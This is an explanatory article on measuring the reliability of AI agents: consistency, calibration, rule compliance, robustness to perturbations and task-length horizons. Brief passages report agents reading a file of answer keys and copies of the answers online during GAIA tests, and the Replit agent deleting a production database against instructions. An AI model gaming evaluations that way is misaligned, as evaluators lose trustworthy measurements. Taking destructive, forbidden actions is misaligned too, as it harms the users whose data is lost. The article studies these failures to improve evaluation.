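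The cap at 1 also biases the ratio slightly downward. Suppose wording makes no difference to agent B, and researchers give it 130 attempts with each version. Chance alone would move the ratio by about 0.06 in either direction. Because the cap counts any ratio above 1 as 1, B would average about 0.975. Small differences near the top of the scale are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between agents.

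Rabanser and colleagues changed one condition at a time, but a real customer may phrase a request oddly while the database is timing out. *ReliabilityBench* combines the conditions and measures success as a "reliability surface" that depends on the number of repeated runs, the strength of the rewording and the rate of faults.

### Confidence as a warning of failure

An agent that fails one task in five is much easier to use if its owner can tell which one. The predictability metrics measure whether the agent's own confidence rating helps the owner do this.

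Calibration compares an agent's confidence with its accuracy over groups of tasks. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports about 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether the agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence ratings don't help predict which runs will fail. If agent B reports 80% confidence on every task, its calibration is 1 in the long run, but its discrimination is 0.5 because every rating is the same. Its Brier score, which reflects both properties, would be 0.84. Agent A would get the same three scores if it also reported 80% every time. But A's results never change, so it could in principle report 100% on the eight tasks it solves and 0% on the other two, and score 1 on all three metrics.

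Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell for some of the newest models. The most accurate agent in Princeton University's tracker has an accuracy of 80.0%, a calibration of 0.80 and a discrimination of only 0.54. On tau-bench, setting aside the tasks with the lowest ratings barely raised most agents' accuracy on the rest. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed modest gains.

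Better calibration need not mean that agents judge themselves better. The paper describes the agents as severely overconfident on tau-bench. If all of an agent's calibration error is overconfidence, adding that error to its accuracy gives its average stated confidence. For the three models whose tau-bench pages appear above, the sums are:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Implied average confidence |
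|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.329 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.728 | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.890 | 90.5% |

All three models apparently reported nearly the same confidence. GPT-5.5 is better calibrated mainly because it solved more tasks, which brought its accuracy closer to that confidence. Its discrimination also rose, from GPT-5.2's 0.57 to 0.72, and higher accuracy alone would not produce that improvement.

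An agent gives its rating after it finishes, so a low rating can prompt a person to check the work but can't stop a refund the agent has already sent. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objects that the wording of the question can affect the rating. Rabanser and colleagues reply that ordinary users of commercial models have few other options, because the companies don't expose the models' internal probabilities, training a separate predictor requires labelled data, and using a second model as a judge adds cost and delay.

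### Broken rules and their consequences

Compliance counts how often an agent breaks a rule, and harm severity measures how bad the violations are. The tau-bench rules include checking a caller's identity, charging the right amount and refusing to make unauthorized exceptions. GPT-4o scores each violation, and the scoring program gives it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The combined safety score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity).

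Claude 3 Haiku followed the rules in 35.9% of its tau-bench runs and had a harm severity score of 0.3, so its safety score is 1 − (1 − 0.359) × (1 − 0.3), or 0.55. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.4 is somewhat worse, since it implies an average weight of 0.6, between medium and high. The weights are also lenient. The instructions given to GPT-4o place the exposure of personal data in the "high" band, from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but the scoring program gives any score from 5.5 to 8 a medium weight. GPT-5.5's harm score is based on only five violations in 78 runs, so changing one judgement would noticeably change it.

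A test of this size is likely to miss rare disasters. If an agent deletes a customer's records once in a thousand runs, there is a more than 90% chance that it won't do so in 78 runs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents as commonly having mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. The paper keeps the four dimensions and adds two, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

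### Combining the metrics into one score

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the average of its outcome, trajectory and resource scores, robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide the rare disasters of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

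This scheme gives one ninth of the score to whether an agent gets the same result twice and another ninth to whether it follows the same trajectory. A company that cares only about results could drop trajectories and resources from the consistency score, which reverses the order of the tracker's top three agents. Less than 0.01 then separates the three, so none has a meaningful lead, though a published ranking can easily make it look as if one does.

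The PREreview reviewer also criticizes the equal weights, since a bank and a research assistant have different needs, and asks whether some of the metrics measure the same thing. At least one metric, the Brier score, overlaps heavily with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93 across the tracker's 15 agents. Outcome consistency is less closely tied to accuracy. An agent with 95% accuracy must score at least 0.81, however its failures are distributed, while one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. The paper's description of the twelve metrics as independent of raw accuracy is therefore too strong.

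That is relevant to the first of two objections that Rabanser and colleagues answer in an appendix, which is that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that is always right. But they argue that imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do, and that perfect scores will stay rare because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. The argument holds for outcome consistency and prompt robustness, which vary widely among agents of similar accuracy, but it is weaker for the Brier score.

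The other objection is that people don't always want reliability in this sense. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is useless, and an agent that tries several routes may get around an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent. They answer that developers can reweight the metrics, or leave some out, to suit the job. This is reasonable, but it makes the individual scores more informative than the total.

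Engineers may have a more basic objection, because they define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, and none of the twelve metrics is such a probability. The appendix gives the reasons. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, so people don't agree on what counts as a failure. Users can ask it for almost anything, so there is no fixed range of demands to test. The websites and software around it also keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore present the metrics as a working tool until the field settles these definitions.

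They also argue that the metrics would have given warning of real failures, such as the Replit coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They matched each incident, after the fact, to the metrics that might have caught it, but did not test the Replit agent itself. Nobody has yet shown that agents with higher scores cause fewer incidents.

### Faulty tests

Some of the tau-bench tasks the study left out had the wrong passenger details in their answer keys, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version. Others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, or to book travel on dates that had already passed.

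Limiting the benchmark to verified tasks changed the scores substantially. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration of 0.68 on all 50 tasks. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, also from Princeton, lists an accuracy of 67.7% and a calibration of 0.81 on the 26 verified tasks. Calibration suffers when an answer key is wrong because an agent that solves the task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident. Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent on the verified tasks, but consistency and robustness did not improve reliably.

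The Princeton team audited the GAIA scaffold and found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some went directly to websites hosting a copy of them. The team blocked both routes before the final version of the paper. It also added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Such a bug lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, because an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score.

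The scaffold can affect an agent's scores as much as the model does. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, so its scores describe each model in one particular setup. On *HAL*, the same Princeton University group's general leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, after the group switched to a scaffold built on Claude Code. It did better still after the group corrected some grading errors, and the group then declared the benchmark solved. A similar change of scaffold could alter an agent's reliability scores, and Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also caution that using temperature 0 may overstate reliability, since developers often need a higher setting to get the best accuracy.

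### How many runs does a comparison need?

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times a developer would need to run each of two versions of an agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, at the usual 5% significance level. A run is one pass through all 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. The three columns use the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they found between runs.

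| Real improvement | Std. dev. 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures match a standard formula in which the number of runs needed is about 15.7 × (σ/δ)², rounded up, where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the improvement. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs. At median variation, confirming a two-point gain takes nine runs of each version, or 9,000 task attempts in all, and confirming a one-point gain takes 36,000 attempts.

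Smaller benchmarks need more runs because chance affects their average scores more. If each task in a 26-task set varied as much as tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified do at the median, the standard deviation between runs would be about 6.6 points. Five runs per agent could then reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. A gap of a few points between two agents on the verified tau-bench tasks could easily be due to chance.

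Extra runs can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. They show more precisely how two agents compare on those tasks, but the agents might rank differently on others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists the choice of tasks, their difficulty, the judge and the software environment among the things that can change a ranking. It recommends splitting the variance into components to check whether one agent is better overall or only suits some of the tasks.

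In a related proposal cited by Bjarnason and colleagues, Mustahsan and colleagues suggested in December 2025 measuring an agent's stability with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance differences between runs of the same task, so it is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B.

The published results give a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation for real agents. Multiplying the variance of the whole-run score by the number of tasks gives the average variance within a task. For DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, that is 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11. The total variance of a single attempt at its 34.4% success rate is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. These estimates are imprecise because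 the variance comes from only ten runs, but they put the two models in the same order as their pass^k results.

Mustahsan and colleagues found that stability varies with the complexity of the task and the capability of the model. The intraclass correlation also depends on the mix of tasks, so adding some trivial tasks and some impossible ones to a benchmark raises it, even if the agent behaves as before on the rest. A good agent can also have a low correlation. One that solves every task with probability 0.95 has a correlation of 0, the same as agent B, although its outcome consistency is 0.81. The correlation is therefore most useful for comparing agents on the same tasks, and only alongside their accuracy.

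## How much do rewording, tool replies and changes in the environment matter?

An agent's input can change in the request, the replies from its tools, or the software it works with. The request might come from a passenger who wants to move a flight from 22 May to 23 May.

- Wording: the passenger writes "can u push my flight a day" instead of "Please change my departure to 23 May".
- Tool replies: the flight search times out, returns a list that breaks off halfway, or returns yesterday's prices.
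- Environment: the airline renames the field `flight_number` to `flightNumber`, or moves the "Confirm" button on its website.

In each case the passenger should still end up on the 23 May flight. The agent also still has everything it needs after a rewording or a moved button, and after a timeout if a second attempt works.

Other faults remove information the agent needs. If the passenger forgets to give the new date, the agent has to find it elsewhere, ask for it or stop. If it books a flight anyway, it is guessing, even if it picks the right date. Researchers therefore can't score missing information the same way as a harmless change. *ReliabilityBench* similarly separates recoverable tool faults, such as a timeout, where a retry can succeed, from unrecoverable ones, such as a suspended account.

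### Counting flipped outcomes

Average scores can hide the effect of a perturbation. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer runs an agent once on each of 100 tasks, then rewords the instructions and runs it again. The agent solves 80 tasks before the rewording and 78 after, which looks harmless. The individual results might look like this:

| | Succeeds after rewording | Fails after rewording |
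|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 71 | 9 |
| Failed before | 7 | 13 |

The outcome flipped on 16 tasks, but some of those would have flipped without any rewording. To find out how many, the developer runs the original instructions a second time. If 12 outcomes flip between the two runs with the original instructions, the rewording accounts for only about 4 of the 16.

This subtraction has a simple mathematical meaning. Let p be a task's chance of success with the original wording and q its chance with the new wording. Two runs, one with each wording, have different outcomes with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the same wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of those two rerun rates from the mixed rate leaves

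(p − q)².

The extra flips therefore measure the average squared change in the tasks' chances of success. An exact calculation needs reruns with both wordings. Four extra flips in 100 could mean that 4 tasks went from certain success to certain failure or the reverse. They could also mean that every task's chance of success shifted by 20 percentage points. Running each task many times would distinguish the two cases.

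The difference between 16 and 12 flips is also weak evidence, because chance alone would typically change it by about 5. If all pairs of runs were independent, the developer would need about 1,200 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

### Rewording the request

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues showed that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points, according to *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026).

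Newer models can be much steadier. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on four office tasks, such as summarizing a support case. These models were not agents, because they answered in a single call without tools, but the study included reruns with nothing changed, which most agent studies lack.

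For each pair of answers, GPT-4.1 judged whether the content differed and, if so, whether the quality had changed for better or worse. The table shows the share of pairs in which the quality changed, calculated from the study's robustness scores.

| Change to the prompt | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 5.7% | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| Spelling, spacing, tone or paraphrase | 14.5% | 9.3% | 23.9% |
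| Different output format | 16.0% | 8.8% | 25.5% |
| Translation into another language | 20.8% | 10.9% | 43.0% |
| Sections in a different order | 23.7% | 8.8% | 36.7% |

The quality of GPT-5.2's answers changed in 9.3% of cases after small edits, but it also changed in 6.7% of cases when the same prompt was rerun (first row), so the edits account for less than 3 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, they account for almost 17 points. Across all 11 models, reruns explain about 40% of the apparent effect of small edits. The rerun figures also include some inconsistency from the judge, GPT-4.1, which may rate similar answers differently.

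A model with a good average can still have one serious weakness. Ministral 3 8B ranked third overall, but the quality of its answers changed in 42% of pairs when the prompt asked for YAML, a common data format. The averages for reordered sections are less dependable than the others, because one model's score varied by about 21 points between repetitions of the experiment.

### Do paraphrases matter more than formatting?

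Zhang and Guo studied agents directly and divided edits to a question into two classes. "Meaning-bearing" edits paraphrase the question or replace some of its words with synonyms. "Presentation" edits reorder the question's sentences, turn it into a list or add an irrelevant sentence. Both are meant to leave the correct answer unchanged.

The study tested ten models, from a one-billion-parameter Llama to DeepSeek-V3, on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that require facts from several documents. Each model worked in two scaffolds. In one, it reasoned in steps before answering, and in the other, ReAct, it alternated reasoning with actions. In all, the agents answered 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 edited versions.

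Zhang and Guo counted how often the answer to an edited question differed from the agent's original answer, whether or not either was correct. Meaning-bearing edits changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than presentation edits of similar size. The gap was positive in 64 of 68 combinations of model, question set and scaffold. It stayed between 18.9 and 20.9 points under four measures of edit size.

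The study reports no reruns without edits, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway. This matters less for the difference between the two classes' rates, because ordinary variation affects both and roughly cancels out.

The size of the gap is doubtful for other reasons. A small Qwen model wrote the paraphrases and synonym versions, and another Qwen model checked them, so some rewordings may have changed the question's meaning. The presentation edits carried less of that risk because simple rules produced them. The gap was 11.1 points in the 48 combinations that didn't test a Qwen model, which implies a gap of about 40 points in the 20 that did. When a model from a different family rejudged a sample of the decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.

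Zhang and Guo also predicted, before testing an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, that it would show a clear gap where a capable agent faces a manageable task. The gap in those conditions had averaged 13 points in the original models, but it averaged only 1.1 in the new one. The original results in that test are also puzzling, because the gap was positive in only 14 of 28 combinations, which is hard to reconcile with 64 of 68. Paraphrases may well disturb agents more than formatting does, but the evidence doesn't support a figure of 20 points.

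The study's other measure, cascade depth, describes how long an edit's effect lasts. After the edited run first differs from the original, it counts the consecutive steps in the edited run that match no later step in the original. The score is low if the edited run soon returns to the original steps and high if it never does.

In 1,800 runs of the eleventh model, cascades were slightly deeper after meaning-bearing edits than after presentation edits, by 0.17 steps. The agent usually began with the same action after both kinds of edit, but from the second step its written reasoning drifted further from the original after meaning-bearing edits. Zhang and Guo call this "stealth divergence", because someone who monitors only the first action would miss it. Among the original ten models, the difference in depth was reliable only on school arithmetic, where it was 0.38 steps.

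Rewording a request probably does more harm on some kinds of tasks than on others. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a reworded request in tau-bench usually leads to one of the same few valid sequences of tool calls, so an agent that handles rewording well there may not do so in open-ended work.

### Tool faults with and without an error message

Agents cope fairly well with faults that produce a clear error. Rabanser and colleagues found this for timeouts and server errors, and *ReliabilityBench* has similar results for two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One of its tests disrupted about one tool call in six, using a single type of fault at a time. The agents completed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with cut-off replies and 75 with rate limits, which are temporary refusals to accept more requests.

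The completion counts for the different faults are within four runs of each other, a gap too small to rank the faults reliably. The transcripts are more informative, since they show that some agents abandoned the task after a rate-limit error when they only had to wait and try again. Rewording the instructions reduced completions more than the faults did. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 155 of 160 runs with the original instructions and 141 with versions that added paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections.

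A wrong tool reply is harder for an agent to handle when it comes without an error message. If a flight search returns yesterday's price, the agent sees no sign that it should try again. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for recovery from tool failures, notes that earlier benchmarks rarely measured separately how well agents recover from noise or failed calls.

### Wrong, missing and unnecessary information

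The broadest test of newer agents comes from Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*. They altered one of four inputs at a time:

- the user's request
- the written procedure for the task
- the context carried over from an earlier conversation
- the tool contract, meaning the names, descriptions and formats of the available tools

A language model altered each input in three ways, by removing information, adding unnecessary information or making some of it incorrect. This gives 12 kinds of perturbation. Another language model checked that the goal was the same and that the task was still solvable.

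Ten models, all run in the Codex CLI scaffold, attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, while Toolathlon requires agents to use several software applications. Each model attempted every task once in clean form and once with each kind of perturbation.

| | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, perturbed |
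|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

All ten models did worse on both benchmarks, which is strong evidence that the perturbations hurt performance. The figures for single models are much less certain because the study did not repeat the unperturbed runs, and each model's score without perturbations comes from only 25 runs. If results on these tasks varied between runs as much as those on SWE-Bench-Verified, chance alone would typically move that score by almost 7 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's drops of 4 to 5 points are smaller than that, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop of 41 points is far larger.

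The most harmful type of perturbation depended on the benchmark. For the five models with detailed results, adding unnecessary information did the most damage on APEX-Agents, and changing the written procedure did more damage than changing the other inputs. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other perturbation.

Agents could still succeed when information was missing, because Xu and colleagues added a simulated user who would supply it if asked. Low scores on these tasks therefore often reflect a failure to ask or look, rather than confusion about harmless wording.

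In one APEX-Agents task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. Investors valued the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times the target's annual earnings of $466 million. The correct method multiplies the target's earnings by the difference between these ratios, which gives (17.1 − 4.5) × $466 million, or about $5,872 million.

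The researchers deleted the 17.1 ratio from notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price. It didn't ask the user for the missing ratio, even though the request mentioned the buyer's ratios.

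This lack of checking was common. Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed the perturbed version of a task but had completed the clean one. In 27 runs, the agent never wrote that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that an instruction, document or tool had been altered. The most common first mistake, made in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Because there was only one run per condition, a few of these runs might have failed even without the perturbation.

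Inaccurate tool descriptions may be especially harmful. In tests of Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, false descriptions lowered the success rate by 21 points. One wrongly said that a file-reading tool could open only certain types of file. Removing a tool lowered the rate by 5 points, and adding a fake one lowered it by 4. Xu and colleagues suggest that a false description is worse because the tool still runs and returns no error. The explanation is plausible, but the differences are based on few tests. False descriptions led to four lost successes in 19 tests, removing a tool led to one in 19, and adding a fake tool led to one in 23.

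### A few very long runs

Perturbations barely changed the length of a typical run. Xu and colleagues divided the length of each perturbed run by the length of the matching clean run, measuring length in tool calls, turns and tokens. For every type of perturbation and every input, the median ratio was between 0.82 and 1.11. Two of the 28 comparisons were statistically significant, which is about as many as chance would produce.

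When the agent was given incorrect information or its carried-over context was changed, the perturbed runs used nearly twice as many input tokens on average, although the median ratio of perturbed to unperturbed usage was below 1. The standard deviation of these ratios was close to 6. The averages were higher than the medians because the agent kept repeating similar steps in a few runs. For example, if 97 runs in 100 kept their usual length and 3 became 34 times longer, the average ratio would be about 2 and the standard deviation about 5.6.

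These long runs are expensive. After a perturbation, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, although the median number of tokens barely changed. The number of successes per million tokens fell by 44%. A company that budgets for the typical run would underestimate its costs. A limit on tokens or steps would stop the worst loops.

Plain reruns would be useful here too, because clean runs can also loop, and an average of ratios tends to exceed 1 even when nothing has changed. If every run costs either $1 or $3 with equal probability, the ratio of one run's cost to another's is 1 half the time, 3 a quarter of the time and ⅓ a quarter of the time, which averages 1.33. Part of the apparent doubling may therefore be ordinary variation.

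### Moved buttons and redesigned websites

The perturbation tests by Rabanser and colleagues left out updated tool versions, reorganized databases and shifting page layouts, but several other studies have tested agents on changing interfaces.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, built ten websites and gave eight models the same 149 tasks under seven conditions. In one condition, they moved, rotated and resized parts of the page. In another, they filled the page's code with hidden and misleading elements. They also made 35% of actions fail, added pop-up windows, and required a double click where a single click had worked. The table shows the percentage of intermediate milestones that the agents reached, with averages calculated from the published scores.

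| Condition | Average of 8 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| Cluttered page code | 49.9 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Failed actions | 46.2 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Shifted layout | 45.8 | 41.6 | 49.1 |
| Pop-up windows | 43.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Double click, with a notice | 31.3 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| Double click, without a notice | 26.2 | 28.9 | 23.4 |

Human volunteers completed every task in every condition. Changes to a page's appearance lowered the agents' scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while requiring a double click without warning halved them. The double click changed how the website worked, so an agent had to notice that its click had only selected the button and then try something else.

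The limit of 100 steps per task makes some of these drops larger. Agents needed about 50 to 80 steps on the clean sites, where people needed 7. With the unannounced double click, they averaged 82 to 98 steps, so many probably reached the limit before they finished. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents' results vary with an app's design, separately from how much they vary between identical runs. They gave seven agents 15 simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in eight versions of the same apps. Some versions differed in colour or font, and others had longer text, misleading text or German labels. Each agent did each task three times in every version.

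Results were fairly steady within one version but varied much more across versions. For three of the agents, the standard deviation across all versions was more than twice that within a single version, so differences between versions accounted for at least three quarters of the variance. The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small model, ranged from 4% to 63% across versions. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%.

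No single design was best for every agent. A dark colour scheme hurt UI-TARS, which sees only screenshots, and nearly doubled how often it got stuck in loops. Other agents didn't show the same pattern. A higher screen resolution usually helped UI-TARS but made it much worse with the dark colour scheme. Testing one setting at a time would miss this effect.

How much a redesign affects an agent also depends on whether the agent reads the page's code or looks at its image. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) recreated an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs from different eras of the web, keeping the tasks and data the same. When one small Qwen model worked from screenshots with labelled buttons, it scored between 2.6% and 21.4%, depending on the design. When it worked from text, its scores varied by only 7 to 8 points. A redesign typically changes a page's appearance more than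 its underlying structure.

### What reduces the sensitivity?

Training on varied tasks has the most direct evidence. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, a small text-reading model, on a stronger agent's successful runs, using different sets of designs. The table shows the model's success rates.

| Training data | Oldest design | Modern design | Minimal design, never used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
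| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Oldest design only | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Five designs | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design alone raised the model's score on that design by one point and roughly halved its scores on the other two. Training on five designs improved all three scores, including the one for the unfamiliar design. Some of that gain may come from having more examples, since scores with this training method also rose steadily with the number of examples. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) cites similar evidence from outside the browser, where tool-using agents did worse when their tools differed from those in training.

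In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added faults during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Simulated users were vague, changed their minds or included irrelevant details. Tools returned errors or replies that were incomplete, misleading or padded. The model attempted each task 64 times, with faults in at most half of the attempts. Once its success rate with a type of fault came within 5 percentage points of its rate without faults, the training made that type of fault more severe and frequent.

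Qwen3-32B solved 31.5% of noisy airline tasks before training, 39.0% after training on clean tasks, and 46.0% after the same kind of training with noise added. Across two models and six sets of tasks, adding noise to the training raised scores by 1 to 7 points, with an average of about 4. Training on clean tasks usually accounted for most of the improvement over the untrained models.

The gain in robustness is hard to judge for two reasons. Chen and colleagues report that noisy training also improved results on clean benchmarks, so the model may have become better at the tasks in general without becoming less sensitive to faults. Several of them also built the noisy benchmark, and its faults are similar to those used in training. A test with unfamiliar faults would show whether the benefit extends to other kinds.

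Telling an agent about a change can help without extra training. In tests by Bai and colleagues, a notice about the double-click rule raised the average score from 26.2% to 31.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's score from 28.9% to 39.0%. Even with the notice, most models stayed far below their scores in the unchanged environment.

The evidence for having agents check tool replies is mostly indirect. In the acquisition task, the agent would have found the missing ratio by looking at the slide deck again, but Xu and colleagues did not test an agent with an added checking step. *ReliabilityBench* compared a plain ReAct agent with Reflexion, in which the agent reviews its own failures. The plain agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but these results don't suggest that extra reflection helps. Checking against an outside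 source, such as comparing a price with the airline's database, might work better than asking the model to reconsider.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of these results seem to conflict. Adding irrelevant text belongs to the milder class of edits in Zhang and Guo's study, but unnecessary information was the most harmful type of change on APEX-Agents. However, Zhang and Guo added only one explicitly irrelevant sentence, while Xu and colleagues' instructions for altering a request or procedure called for at least 300 words of plausible background or unrelated material.

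Findings on reordering also differ. Zhang and Guo moved sentences within a question and found that this, too, had a mild effect. Bogavelli and colleagues moved whole sections of a longer prompt, such as the source material and the output instructions, and found the largest average effect of any change they tested.

Tests of technical faults vary just as much. The fault injector that Rabanser and colleagues used may have retried most failed calls before the agent saw an error. Bai and colleagues made about a third of clicks and text entries fail and left the agent to notice. The same agent could therefore score high on the first kind of test and low on the second.

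Matching edits by size, as Zhang and Guo did, solves only part of this problem. Changing "Friday" to "Monday" alters just three letters but ruins the booking, while rewriting the whole message more politely may leave the task unchanged. A better comparison would test each perturbation at several strengths and plot how quickly the success rate falls as the strength increases. The *StressWeb* software lets researchers adjust the strength, but Bai and colleagues published results for only one moderate setting. *ReliabilityBench* used two strengths of rewording, and success fell more steeply with the lighter one.

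Even well-calibrated artificial changes may not resemble those an agent encounters in real use. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, points out that most robustness tests use synthetic or temporary changes. Real apps also differ permanently between users, because each user's history, contacts and saved items change what appears on the screen. An agent could therefore pass every test in which buttons are moved and still work reliably for one user and badly for another.

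## How quickly does success fall as tasks get longer?

Suppose a task takes n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. (The formula for pass^k looks similar, but k counts separate runs, while n counts steps within one run.)

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
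| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do tasks ten times as long with about the same success rate. Short tests make such a difference in error rate look small. The agents in the first two rows score 90% and 99% on ten-step tasks, but on 100-step tasks the first fails most of the time and the second usually succeeds.

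The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, whatever happened in the other steps, and that an agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents break both assumptions. For example, a coding agent may read an error message and repair the file it broke. If it repairs half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and it completes 61% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

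The result also changes when some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes all of the first half and 13% of the second, or 57% overall. Success can also fall faster than the formula predicts, for instance if a model makes more errors when its context contains earlier ones.

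### Task length in human time

Step count is a poor way to compare different kinds of tasks, because one agent may write a program in a single tool call and another in twenty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

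success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. This is a log-logistic curve, which also gives horizons for other success rates, such as 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes human professionals, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR wants tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. The professionals came to each task without background knowledge, like new employees, so someone who knew the project could often finish sooner.

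### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with only one number per agent. It assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of failing in the next minute of task length, given no failure so far, is always the same. An agent with a 50% horizon of H then completes a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/H).

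H is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The curve is the pⁿ model with minutes of human work in place of steps, so the predicted success rate for an hour-long task is the same whether the task is divided into six parts or sixty. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

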